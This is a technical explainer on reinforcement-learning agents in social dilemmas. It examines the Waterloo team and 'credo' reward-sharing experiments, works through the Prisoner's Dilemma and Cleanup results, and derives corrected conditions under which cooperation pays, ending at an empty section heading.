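# Teams, credo and population-wide cooperation among learning agents in social dilemmas

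## Social dilemmas and why independent learners defect

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, here called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever brought more of it. Agents that each learn from their own reward mostly learn to defect in social dilemmas, and a common remedy is to give every agent the average reward of the whole population. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tried an arrangement between these two by dividing agents into teams that shared reward only among their own members. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate even with agents from other teams once the benefit of cooperating was five or ten times its cost. In Cleanup,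 a game in which apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, six agents in two or three teams earned more than six agents that shared everything. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then let each agent's reward mix its own, its team's and the whole population's results in fixed proportions, which they call its credo. One such mixture earned 305.5 per agent and episode in Cleanup, against 230.3 under full sharing. The cooperation between teams is surprising because an agent gets no share of what agents on other teams earn, so it has no obvious reason to help them. It is also surprising that other arrangements beat full sharing in Cleanup, because agents that all receive the same average have no conflict of interest that would lower it.

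### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest case. Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c and gives the other agent a benefit b, which is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, values that recur in the Waterloo experiments, an agent earns:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
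|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 4 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 5 | 0 |

Defecting earns an agent 5 instead of 4 if the other agent cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Either way, defecting earns 1 more, which is the cost c of cooperating. The benefit b doesn't affect this difference because an agent's own move has no effect on the benefit it receives. But b does affect what the pair earns together. Each act of cooperation takes 1 from one agent and gives 5 to the other, so their combined earnings are 8 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 0 if neither does.

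A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by defecting.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a wider definition that separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, here 5 − 4. Fear is the loss avoided by not being the only cooperator, here 0 − (−1). The definition requires at least one motive, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

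### One-shot, repeated and stochastic games

All this holds for a one-shot game, in which the agents meet only once. In a repeated game, agents that remember earlier rounds can reward and punish each other. Suppose both play grim trigger, a strategy in which each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Suppose also that a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Endless cooperation is then worth (b − c)/(1 − γ), while a defector collects b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is worth more if γ exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 in the example. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive this condition for reinforcement learners. For a more forgiving strategy, which returns to cooperation after both agents have defected, they find that γ must exceed c/(b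 − c), or 0.25.

Those conditions are easy to meet, but meeting them only makes cooperation possible. Under the Folk Theorem, a standard result about long repeated games, a huge range of outcomes can be equilibria, and which one a population reaches depends on the details of learning. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners whose moves depended on their opponent's previous move. The population ended in unconditional defection when all learned at the same speed, but close to full cooperation when their speeds varied widely. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of learners that remember one round and never stop experimenting. These pairs keep switching between patterns of play, and under some settings they spend most of their time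 in cooperative ones.

A stochastic game adds a state of the world that the agents' moves can change. In an example from Geng and colleagues, cooperating gives the other agent a benefit of 5 in a healthy environment and 2 in a degraded one, and lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1 in both. Any defection degrades the environment, and mutual cooperation restores it. Unconditional cooperation is stable once γ exceeds 1/3. Agents don't need to remember past moves, because a defection degrades the environment and so reduces the benefit they get from cooperation in the next round.

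The game in the Waterloo experiments is called an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the name can mislead. Agents play many rounds with randomly chosen counterparts, and when they decide how to act, they know only which team their counterpart belongs to. They therefore cannot repay or punish an individual for an earlier move. For a selfish agent, each meeting is in effect a one-shot game, so ordinary reciprocity cannot explain the cooperation that appeared in these experiments.

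### How an independent learner works

An independent learner learns only from its own observations, actions and reward, with no central controller. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the learner corrects that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

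The error, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the learner corrects in each update. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random, since otherwise it might never learn that another action is better.

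A table of estimates becomes unmanageable when there are many situations. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network and trains it on random samples of stored experience. In the Waterloo Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent has its own network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The network takes the counterpart's team as input and outputs a value for each of the two moves. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

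Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising those of actions that led to more reward, instead of choosing actions from estimates of their value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the Waterloo group used for Cleanup, is a policy-gradient method that limits how much the behaviour can change in one update. In the Cleanup experiments, each agent sees a 15 by 15 window around itself and trains for 160 million steps.

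Neither method models the other learners. As Leibo and colleagues put it, each learner treats the others as part of the environment, and that environment keeps changing because the others are learning too.

### Why two such learners drift to defection

If two Q-learners without memory play the game above and each starts by cooperating half the time, cooperation earns a learner 4 or −1, depending on the other's move, for an average of 1.5. Defection earns 5 or 0, for an average of 2.5. Discounting makes no difference, because the next round looks the same whatever the learner just did, so both estimates include the same future value. The estimate for defection settles above the one for cooperation, and the learner defects except when it explores.

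The other learner has gone through the same process, so each now receives less cooperation and lowers its estimates for both actions. If each explores by choosing at random on one move in ten, it now cooperates on one move in twenty. Cooperation is then worth −0.75 on average and defection 0.25, so defection is still better by 1. Each learner earns about 0.2 a round when it could have had 4, and sees no sign in its own experience that cooperating would help.

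Policy-gradient learners go the same way, and here there is a proof. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, add c to every payoff in the table, which leaves the differences between moves unchanged. Let x be an agent's probability of cooperating. With two rounds per episode and randomly matched partners, x changes on average as

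$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -4\alpha c\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperation always declines, fastest when x is one half and slowly when x is near 0 or 1. The benefit b does not appear, so cooperation declines however large the benefit is. Russell and colleagues prove that the whole population converges to pure defection under these average dynamics, even if agents keep the same partner for the entire episode. Repetition does not help because these learners cannot remember what their partner did.

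Geng and colleagues show an exception: two identical Q-learners in the one-shot game can get stuck near cooperation if they start with optimistic estimates and explore too little. This requires ε < 1 − √(c/b), about 0.55 for the payoffs above, which is not very restrictive. Defection is still the better move in this state, but the learners miss it because their estimates are biased. With enough exploration, the state disappears. Cooperation between Q-learners therefore does not prove that cooperating is the better move for them.

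The exception did not appear in the Waterloo experiments with selfish agents. Radke and colleagues ran 25 DQN agents with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents that received only their own reward "immediately learn defection" towards everyone, including their own teammates.

### Dilemmas without a "cooperate" button

In real social dilemmas such as overfishing, people cooperate or defect through a course of behaviour rather than a single move. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to capture this. In these games, agents move about, see only part of their surroundings and act over hundreds of steps. To check that a game qualifies, the researchers train some agents to cooperate and others to defect, match them against each other, and see whether the average rewards have the structure of a social dilemma.

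In one of their two games, Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. Selfish DQN agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and attacked when apples were scarce. Agents that gave more weight to future reward attacked more readily, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, valuing future reward makes cooperation possible. Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a game of joint hunting. The likely reason is that the difficult skill is aiming at a rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. Whether agents learn to cooperate therefore depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn as well as on its reward.

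These results are from 2017 and involve two learners. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide a current benchmark with more agents in *SocialJax*, a set of nine games taken mainly from an older suite, Melting Pot. They trained PPO agents on individual rewards, on a common reward, and on mixtures of the two. In the half-way mixture below, each agent counts another agent's reward half as much as its own.

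| Game | Agents | Own reward only | Half-way mixture | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 7 | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

Selfish learners come last in every row. In Harvest they strip the apple patches, and a patch with no apples left never regrows. In Cleanup they earn nothing. At least three agents must clean before apples grow, so an agent that cleans alone gets no reward for it. Agents in the benchmark's standard set-up share a single network, so they are arguably not fully independent, but Guo and colleagues also trained separate networks and got essentially the same learning curves.

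The last row is also relevant to the Waterloo result. In Cleanup, common reward does far better than selfishness, but the half-way mixture earns almost twice as much as common reward. Guo and colleagues used seven agents, no teams and their own version of the game, so they did not replicate the 2023 experiment. Their result still supports the more general finding that full sharing can fall well short of the best result.

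Newer work also finds that selfish learners fail to cooperate. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) includes a game called Escape Room, in which an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever and a door opens if at least half the agents pull. Each agent waiting at the door then earns 10. Five agents could earn a total of 17, with three pulling and two waiting. Selfish PPO learners earn 0, because pulling only ever benefits other agents. Agents built on language models do better but still free-ride, meaning they benefit from what others provide without contributing their share. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), current frontier models began by sharing the work of cleaning a river, then left it to fewer and fewer agents over successive trials. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

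### What "globally beneficial" can mean

The simplest measure is the total reward the agents earn. Radke and colleagues report the mean population reward, the average per agent, which ranks outcomes the same way when the number of agents is fixed. The contest built on Melting Pot also scores average reward. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), it rescales the average so that a score above 1 is better than the best baseline method and a score below 0 is worse than the worst baseline.

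An average can hide agents that get nothing. The Waterloo papers therefore also report equality, defined as one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

$$\text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N^2\,\overline{R}}$$

Here R_i is the reward of agent i, N the number of agents and R̄ their mean reward. The double sum adds up the difference between every pair of agents. If four of six agents earn 600 each and two earn nothing, the mean is 400, the double sum is 9,600 and equality is 1 − 9,600/28,800, or about 0.67. If one of the six earns all the reward, equality is 1/6, not 0. Equality is undefined when the mean reward is zero, as it is when everyone defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses a coarser measure, the reward of the worst-off agent.

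Sustainability is harder to measure. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* uses the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so a population that depletes its resource early scores low. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map in Harvest, but they found this measure flawed because agents trained to be altruistic sometimes left others apples that nobody then picked, which raised the count and lowered the reward. A healthy resource is also not always a sign of cooperation. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which selfish learners in Harvest first ruined the apple fields and later let them recover, but only because they had learned to knock one another out of the game.

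The equality figures in the Waterloo papers also need careful interpretation, because Radke and colleagues compute them from reward after sharing. Sharing leaves the average reward unchanged, as long as all agents share by the same rule, but it changes equality. When every agent receives the population's average reward, equality is 1 by definition, even if two agents pick all the apples while the other four spend the whole game cleaning the river.

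## How credo divides an agent's reward between self, team and system

In the Waterloo experiments, the team structure determines which agents share reward with each other, and the credo determines how much they share.

A team is a fixed subset of the population whose members share some of their reward. The teams here are not direct rivals, and all of them can do well at once. In much earlier work on learning agents, such as capture the flag and hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss. The team structure is the number and size of the teams, so 3/2 means three teams of two. For six agents, the extremes are 6/1, where everyone is alone, and 1/6, where everyone is on one team. In 2022, Radke and colleagues varied the team structure and made teammates share all their reward equally. In 2023, they kept the structure fixed, at 3/2 in Cleanup and 5/5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and varied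 the credo.

### The formula and one time step

A credo consists of three weights that sum to 1: self-focus ψ, team-focus φ and system-focus ω, always in that order. If R_i is what agent i earns from the game, T_i its team, n the size of that team and N the size of the population, the agent's credo reward is

$$R_i^{\text{cr}} = \psi R_i + \varphi\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in T_i} R_j + \omega\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

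The first term is the agent's own reward, the second its team's mean reward and the third the population's mean reward. Both means include the agent, so its own reward still counts even if it has no self-focus. The general model of Radke and colleagues also allows several teams per agent, each with its own weight, and other ways of pooling reward. Their experiments use one team per agent and these simple means.

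Suppose six Cleanup agents in three teams of two have the credo (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which was among the five best in the 2023 experiments. In one time step, one agent on team A and one on team B each eat an apple and earn a reward of 1. Their teammates clean the river, which earns nothing, and team C walks around.

| Agent | Action | Own reward | Team mean | Population mean | Credo reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
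| A1 | Eats an apple | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| A2 | Cleans | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| B1 | Eats an apple | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| B2 | Cleans | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| C1 | Walks | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| C2 | Walks | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Each agent then learns from its own observation, its own action and the single number in the last column. It doesn't receive the other columns or the rule for sharing rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent likewise stores its counterpart's team, its own move and its credo reward, and after each episode it trains on a random batch of 32 such records. It never observes the counterpart's move directly.

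### What a credo means for other agents' rewards

The three weights don't show directly how much an agent cares about any particular other agent, because the groups overlap. An agent's own reward counts in all three terms, a teammate's in two and an outsider's in one, where an outsider is an agent from another team. Radke and colleagues do not list the resulting weights, but they follow from collecting the terms of the formula:

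- own reward: ψ + φ/n + ω/N
- each teammate's reward: φ/n + ω/N
- each outsider's reward: ω/N

For six agents in teams of two, this gives:

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Own reward | The teammate's | Each of four outsiders' |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

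The fourth row is the mixture that did better in Cleanup than full sharing (also called full common interest), shown in the third row. Compared with full sharing, a self-focus of 0.2 doubles the weight on the agent's own reward, from a sixth to a third, and the agent counts its own apple two and a half times as much as anyone else's. In *SocialJax*, the half-way mixture had a ratio of two to one, which for seven agents is equivalent to a credo of (0.125, 0, 0.875), so the two experiments tested fairly similar mixtures.

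The weights a credo implies depend on the size of the population. With 25 agents, (0.2, 0, 0.8) puts a weight of 0.232 on the agent's own reward and 0.032 on each other agent's, so its own reward counts about seven times as much as another's. With six agents, it counts two and a half times as much. Agents with "20 per cent self-focus" in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Cleanup are therefore not equally selfish.

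The formula also limits which attitudes a credo can represent. As long as no weight is negative, an agent never values a teammate's reward above its own, or an outsider's above a teammate's, and it cannot be spiteful. Unlike agents with inequity aversion or some kinds of social value orientation, it also has no direct concern for how evenly reward is spread.

### Why sharing adds no reward

Sharing leaves the total reward unchanged when all agents have the same credo. An apple worth 1 gives ψ + φ/n + ω/N to its picker, φ/n + ω/N to each of the n − 1 teammates, and ω/N to each of the N − n outsiders. These shares add up to ψ + φ + ω, which is 1. In the example above, the agents picked two apples, and their credo rewards total 2 before rounding.

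Credo therefore cannot raise the mean population reward by itself. If agents in Cleanup earn more on average under one credo than another, they must have learned to behave differently and picked more apples. By contrast, Radke's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (2023), cites earlier reward-sharing work in which agents could give others more reward than they had received themselves, so the transfers created new reward.

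The total reward can change when agents have different credos. Suppose one of six agents is fully self-focused and the other five are fully system-focused. When the self-focused agent picks an apple, it receives 1 and the other five receive a sixth each, for a total of 1.83. When one of the other five picks an apple, the self-focused agent receives nothing and the total is 0.83. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) alters the formula for such populations so that the total reward always equals what the agents collect.

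### A motive or a transfer

Credo can be interpreted as either a motive that the designer gives an agent or an actual transfer between agents. In the first case, the designer computes the credo reward and trains the agent on it, but an agent that picks an apple keeps the whole apple. In the second, the agent gives part of the apple to others.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes the transfer explicit. Its agents contract in advance to keep a share s of their future reward and divide the rest equally among the others. In a population of N agents, everyone receives the average reward if s is 1/N, which is full common interest. A credo without team-focus is a contract of this kind with s = ψ + ω/N, so in a population of six, agents with the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) keep a third of what they earn. An earlier paper, *Resolving social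 dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), also covers the general case in which any agent may transfer any share to any other. That case includes team-focus. For example, under (0.2, 0.8, 0), an agent in a team of two keeps 60 per cent of its reward and gives its teammate 40 per cent.

Willis and colleagues ask how much of their own reward agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In a simplified version of one of their examples, n players can each put a dollar into a fund, which multiplies the money by k and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes bears only a share s of the cost, because the contract spreads the rest over the others. The player gets back k/n of a dollar, since everyone gains the same amount and the weights sum to 1. Contributing therefore pays if s is below k/n. With six players and a fund that triples the money, the threshold is one half.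 Agents with the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) have s = 1/3 and would contribute, while agents in teams of two with (0.2, 0.8, 0) have s = 0.6 and would not. Only s matters in this game, regardless of how the agent divides the remainder between teammates and outsiders.

A learner trained on the credo reward behaves the same under either interpretation, because it receives the same number, but the interpretation changes what the results mean. Suppose one teammate picks 600 apples while the other cleans, and both have the credo (0.2, 0.8, 0). Their credo rewards are 360 and 240. The cleaner has 240 apples if credo is a transfer, but none if it is a motive. In the second case, an equality score based on credo reward measures how evenly the training signal is distributed, not how evenly the apples are.

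The two interpretations also have different requirements in a real system. Actual transfers must balance, unlike motives, so the original formula cannot describe transfers when agents have different credos, as the totals of 1.83 and 0.83 show. However, a designer can set the motives only of agents it trains, whereas separately built agents could agree to a transfer if something made them honour it.

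Radke and colleagues treat credo both as a motive and as a transfer of reward. The dictionary sense from which they took the name, "the beliefs or aims which guide someone's actions", suggests a motive, as does their description of how strongly agents optimise for different goals. But they also describe cleaners receiving rewards from pickers, and their equality scores make sense only if rewards are transferred. Their findings about total reward hold under either interpretation.

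### Where the idea came from

The team model draws on older research in which agents followed rules and did not learn. Radke traces this research to Martha Pollack's work on how two agents plan together, in which both had to believe that their actions would achieve a goal they both wanted. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner extended this to more actions and beliefs in a model called SharedPlans. They assumed that agents knew the complete plan beforehand and that the effect of acting together was the sum of individual effects. Grosz and Sarit Kraus later added intentions, so that agents balanced their own success against the group's, and arranged tasks in a tree with the final goal at its root. Milind Tambe used the same kind of hierarchy in STEAM (1997), a general model of teamwork in which sub-teams carry out parts of a larger system's task and use joint intentions to decide what to communicate.

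Radke and colleagues kept the nested levels of goals and the idea that common interest binds a team together, but dropped most of the rest. Only the shared reward connects their agents, which have no shared plan and no model of each other's beliefs.

The other source is organisational psychology, where John Mathieu and colleagues introduced the term "multiteam system" in 2001 for two or more teams that depend on one another to reach collective goals. A typical case is disaster response, where the teams may have different procedures and chains of command. Members have to balance their own goals, their team's and the whole system's, and these are the three components of credo. Radke notes that experiments with people have given conflicting results, such as on whether central leadership or decentralised planning works better, and hopes that simulated agents could give more consistent ones. That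 seems optimistic for findings about people, since human teams have norms, leaders and conversations, which the simulated teams lack.

### An earlier result on partly selfish agents

The closest precedent for mixing rewards is *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, in which Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) studied agents that share a task but prefer different ways of doing it. They give the example of musicians in an ensemble, who have their own tastes but must please one audience. Agent k learns from

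$$R_{k,e} = \alpha_k R_e + (1-\alpha_k) R_k$$

where R_e is the task reward that all agents share, R_k rewards the agent for following its own preference, and α_k sets the balance. An agent with α = 1 is selfless. To create the preferences, Durugkar and colleagues chose a behaviour for each agent, trained the agent to imitate it, and then inferred a reward that would explain it.

They first showed that agents can be somewhat selfish and still reach the best shared outcome. If an agent would gain g in its own preference by abandoning the best joint action, and the shared reward would fall by l, the agent has no reason to deviate when α exceeds g/(g + l). With g = 1 and l = 4, an α above 0.2 is enough. This argument shows that preferences can be harmless, but gives no reason to expect them to help.

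Individual preferences helped in the experiments by Durugkar and colleagues, where purely selfless agents were not the best in either of two tasks. In the first, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap around. In the second, four agents each played one note at a time and had to form a sequence of valid chords. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations of notes are valid. Each task was tested with 23 combinations of preferences and many values of α. A search over 34 runs found predators that caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest baseline took. Their α values were between about 0.09 and 0.35, so they learned mostly from their own preferences. In the chord task, the best agents had α values from 0.49 to 0.98 and scored more than three times as high as selfless ones.

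Radke and colleagues cite this result as comparable to their own finding that slight self-focus improves Cleanup. The two results are less alike than they look, because the predators and musicians face no social dilemma. They all receive the same task reward, so no agent can get a larger share by free-riding. The preferences also add new information, whereas credo only redistributes reward that the agents have already earned. Three of the four hunting preferences came from strategies that can catch the prey, so following them may simply have taught the agents to hunt. Durugkar and colleagues rule out one version of this explanation, that the preferences merely narrowed the search, by testing a preference for random moves. A mixture still did better than selfless agents, though overall performance was lower. They do not explain the gap between their theory and their results.

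### What the model assumes

The credo experiments make three simplifications. First, all teams are the same size, which Radke and colleagues chose to avoid complications in how agents interact. If team sizes differed, the same credo would give agents different weights on their own reward. Under (0, 1, 0), an agent's own reward has a weight of one half in a team of two and one quarter in a team of four. Second, the experimenters assign agents to teams before training, and no agent can leave, join another team or expel a free-rider. Third, every agent has the same credo throughout a run, so the experiments cannot show what happens when a selfish agent joins a generous team.

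Averaging also requires rewards that someone can observe and compare. The 2022 paper assumes that agents value rewards equivalently. This assumption is easy to meet when every apple is worth 1, but much harder when one agent's reward is money and another's is time saved, because changing the units of one reward changes the average and may change what the agents learn. Although the agents decide and learn independently, some system must also collect every agent's reward at each time step and immediately return the right mixture.

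One reason Radke and colleagues give for studying credo is that full common interest may be impossible when different manufacturers build the agents or when people and AI systems work together. In those cases, it may also be impossible to read every participant's reward or put all the rewards on one scale, both of which credo requires. For mixed teams of people and AI, they suggest that performance incentives might change the agents' goals instead, but they do not test this.

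## When cooperation pays in the Prisoner's Dilemma with teams

In both Waterloo papers, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma learned to cooperate "despite the incentive to defect". Radke and colleagues calculated when that incentive exists, in 2022 for agents that share everything with their team and in 2023 for other credos. The 2022 version assumes a different reward from the one the agents received, and the 2023 version also contains an algebra error. When both are corrected, agents have an incentive to defect in fewer of the experiments. A bigger problem is that both versions assume an agent doesn't know whether it is facing a teammate, whereas the agents in the experiments did know.

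### The published condition

Let ν be the chance that an agent's counterpart is a teammate. Radke and colleagues ask when a fully team-focused agent, with the credo (0, 1, 0), does better on average by cooperating. If the counterpart is a teammate, they add up the payoffs of the two players and give each player half. With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent then receives:

| Facing a teammate | The other cooperates | The other defects |
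|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 2 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating with a teammate is worth 2 more than defecting, or (b − c)/2, whatever the teammate does. If the counterpart is an outsider, the ordinary payoffs apply and cooperating costs the agent c. Cooperation therefore pays on average when

$$\nu\,\frac{b-c}{2} - (1-\nu)\,c \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \nu \ge \frac{2c}{b+c}$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. Under this condition, agents that meet teammates less often than that should defect.

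### The same calculation with the reward the agents received

The condition splits the joint payoff of two teammates in half, as if nobody else were on the team, but makes an agent bear the whole loss from helping an outsider. In the experiments, a team-focused agent receives the mean reward of all n members of its team, including rewards from games against outsiders. An agent that gives up 1 to help an outsider therefore loses only 1/n itself, and its teammates bear the rest. The condition would be correct if teammates shared only what they earned from playing each other.

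Radke and colleagues do not redo the calculation with this reward, but the result follows from their definitions. If an agent cooperates instead of defecting, its credo reward changes by

$$\text{with a teammate:}\quad -\psi c + \frac{\varphi(b-c)}{n} + \frac{\omega(b-c)}{N}$$

$$\text{with an outsider:}\quad -\psi c - \frac{\varphi c}{n} + \frac{\omega(b-c)}{N}$$

The first term is the agent's own cost, weighted by its self-focus. The middle term is the change in the team's mean. Helping a teammate raises the team's total by b − c, while helping an outsider lowers it by c. The last term is the change in the population's mean, which is the same in both cases because the recipient is always in the population.

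For a purely team-focused agent that cannot tell teammates from outsiders, the average change is (νb − c)/n. Cooperation then pays if ν is greater than c/b. Team size affects the strength of the incentive but not its direction. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.20, which equals ν in the main 2023 experiment. Cooperating and defecting are therefore equally good on average there, although Radke and colleagues describe defection as the incentivised action.

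The 2022 experiments had 30 agents and six team structures between the two extremes, from two teams of fifteen to fifteen teams of two. Counterparts were equally likely to come from any team, so ν was one divided by the number of teams. Each structure was combined with three values of b, with c fixed at 1, for a total of 18 scenarios. The table lists the structures in which defection gives a higher average payoff than cooperation. It follows Radke and colleagues in counting ties as cooperation.

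| Benefit b | Published threshold for ν | Defection pays in | Corrected threshold for ν | Defection pays in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 6/5, 10/3, 15/2 | 0.10 | 15/2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5/6, 6/5, 10/3, 15/2 | 0.20 | 6/5, 10/3, 15/2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | all six | 0.50 | all except 2/15 |

After the correction, the number of scenarios in which cooperation pays falls from 13 of 18 to 9. The 12 scenarios with a benefit b of 5 or 10 matter most, because agents in them earned about as much as under full sharing. Among these 12, the number falls from 7 to 4. The corrected figures include ties, one for each value of b, so cooperation is strictly better in only 6 of the 18 scenarios.

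### The slip in the condition for mixed credos

For agents with any credo, Radke and colleagues published this condition in 2023:

$$\varphi\left(\nu - \frac{2c}{b+c}\right) + \omega\,\frac{b-c}{2} \ge \psi c$$

The error arises between equations 14 and 17 of their appendix. Equation 14 is correct under their assumptions:

$$-\psi c + \varphi\left[\frac{\nu(b-c)}{2} - c + \nu c\right] + \omega\,\frac{b-c}{2} \ge 0$$

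The expression in square brackets equals (b + c)/2 times (ν − 2c/(b + c)). In the final condition, the factor (b + c)/2 is missing from the team term, but the other two terms are unchanged. Dividing every term by a positive number wouldn't change the condition, so the error makes no difference for a purely team-focused agent, for whom only the team term counts. For a mixed credo, it gives team-focus too little influence. With b = 5 and c = 1, the team term is a third of what it should be.

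The problem is clear when the payoffs are rescaled. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the dilemma, but it makes the self and system terms ten times as large and leaves the team term unchanged. For example, with the credo (0.1, 0.9, 0) and ν = 0.5, the published condition favours cooperation if b = 5 and c = 1, but defection if b = 50 and c = 10.

The slip affects one of the paper's conclusions. Radke and colleagues examined nine environments, with ν at 0.06, 0.2 or 0.5, c at 1, 2 or 3, and b fixed at 5. For mixtures of self-focus and team-focus, they report that cooperation can be the better choice with some self-focus only when c = 1 and ν = 0.5, and that even then defection is better once self-focus reaches 0.2. If the missing factor is restored and their other assumptions are unchanged, cooperation is the better choice in that environment up to a self-focus of one third.

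The system term in the published condition is also wrong for the experiments, but in the opposite direction. It is calculated as if a system-focused agent split the payoff of each game with its counterpart, so that the agent gains (b − c)/2, or 2, by cooperating. In the experiments, such an agent receives the mean reward of all 25 agents, which rises by only (b − c)/25, or 0.16. The published condition therefore favours cooperation under the credo (0.4, 0, 0.6), although cooperating lowers the reward of an agent with that credo by about 0.3.

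With both corrections, the average condition is

$$\frac{\varphi(\nu b - c)}{n} + \frac{\omega(b-c)}{N} \ge \psi c$$

For purely team-focused agents, defection then pays in six of the nine environments, not eight.

### Agents know which team they are facing

Radke and colleagues averaged an agent's incentives over teammates and outsiders to compare the game with the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. But in the experiments, an agent sees only its counterpart's team before it moves. It can learn to treat teammates and outsiders differently, so it has a separate incentive for each, and the average doesn't apply to either decision.

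A purely team-focused agent always gains by helping a teammate, because (b − c)/n is positive, and always loses by helping an outsider, because −c/n is negative. Neither expression contains ν, so how often an agent meets its teammates doesn't affect which move is better, though it may affect how quickly the agent learns.

The next table shows how much an agent gains by cooperating instead of defecting in the main 2023 setting, with b = 5, c = 1 and five teams of five. The figures come from the two formulas for teammates and outsiders and do not appear in the papers.

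| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | With a teammate | With an outsider | Average at ν = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| (0, 1, 0) | +0.80 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | +0.44 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| (0, 0.4, 0.6) | +0.42 | +0.02 | +0.10 |

The average in the second row is misleading. It is zero because a team-focused agent does exactly as well by cooperating with everyone as by defecting against everyone. But the agent does better than either, by 0.16 per game, if it cooperates only with teammates, so team focus solves the dilemma within teams but not between them. If all 25 agents cooperated only with teammates, only a fifth of games would be cooperative, and agents would earn an average of 0.8 per game instead of the 4 they could have earned.

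In all 18 scenarios of the 2022 paper, too, an agent gets more reward by cooperating with a teammate than by defecting, but never by cooperating with an outsider. "Despite the incentive to defect" is therefore too weak a description of how the agents treated outsiders and wrong about how they treated teammates, since the reward encourages cooperation within teams. Only the cooperation with outsiders, which the agents learned when b was 5 or 10, needs another explanation.

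A team-focused agent gains c/n by defecting against an outsider, however well the outsider's team treats it. If it has learned the value of its moves correctly, it has no reason to return that team's generosity later, even though it can see which team its counterpart belongs to.

### How much self-focus cooperation survives

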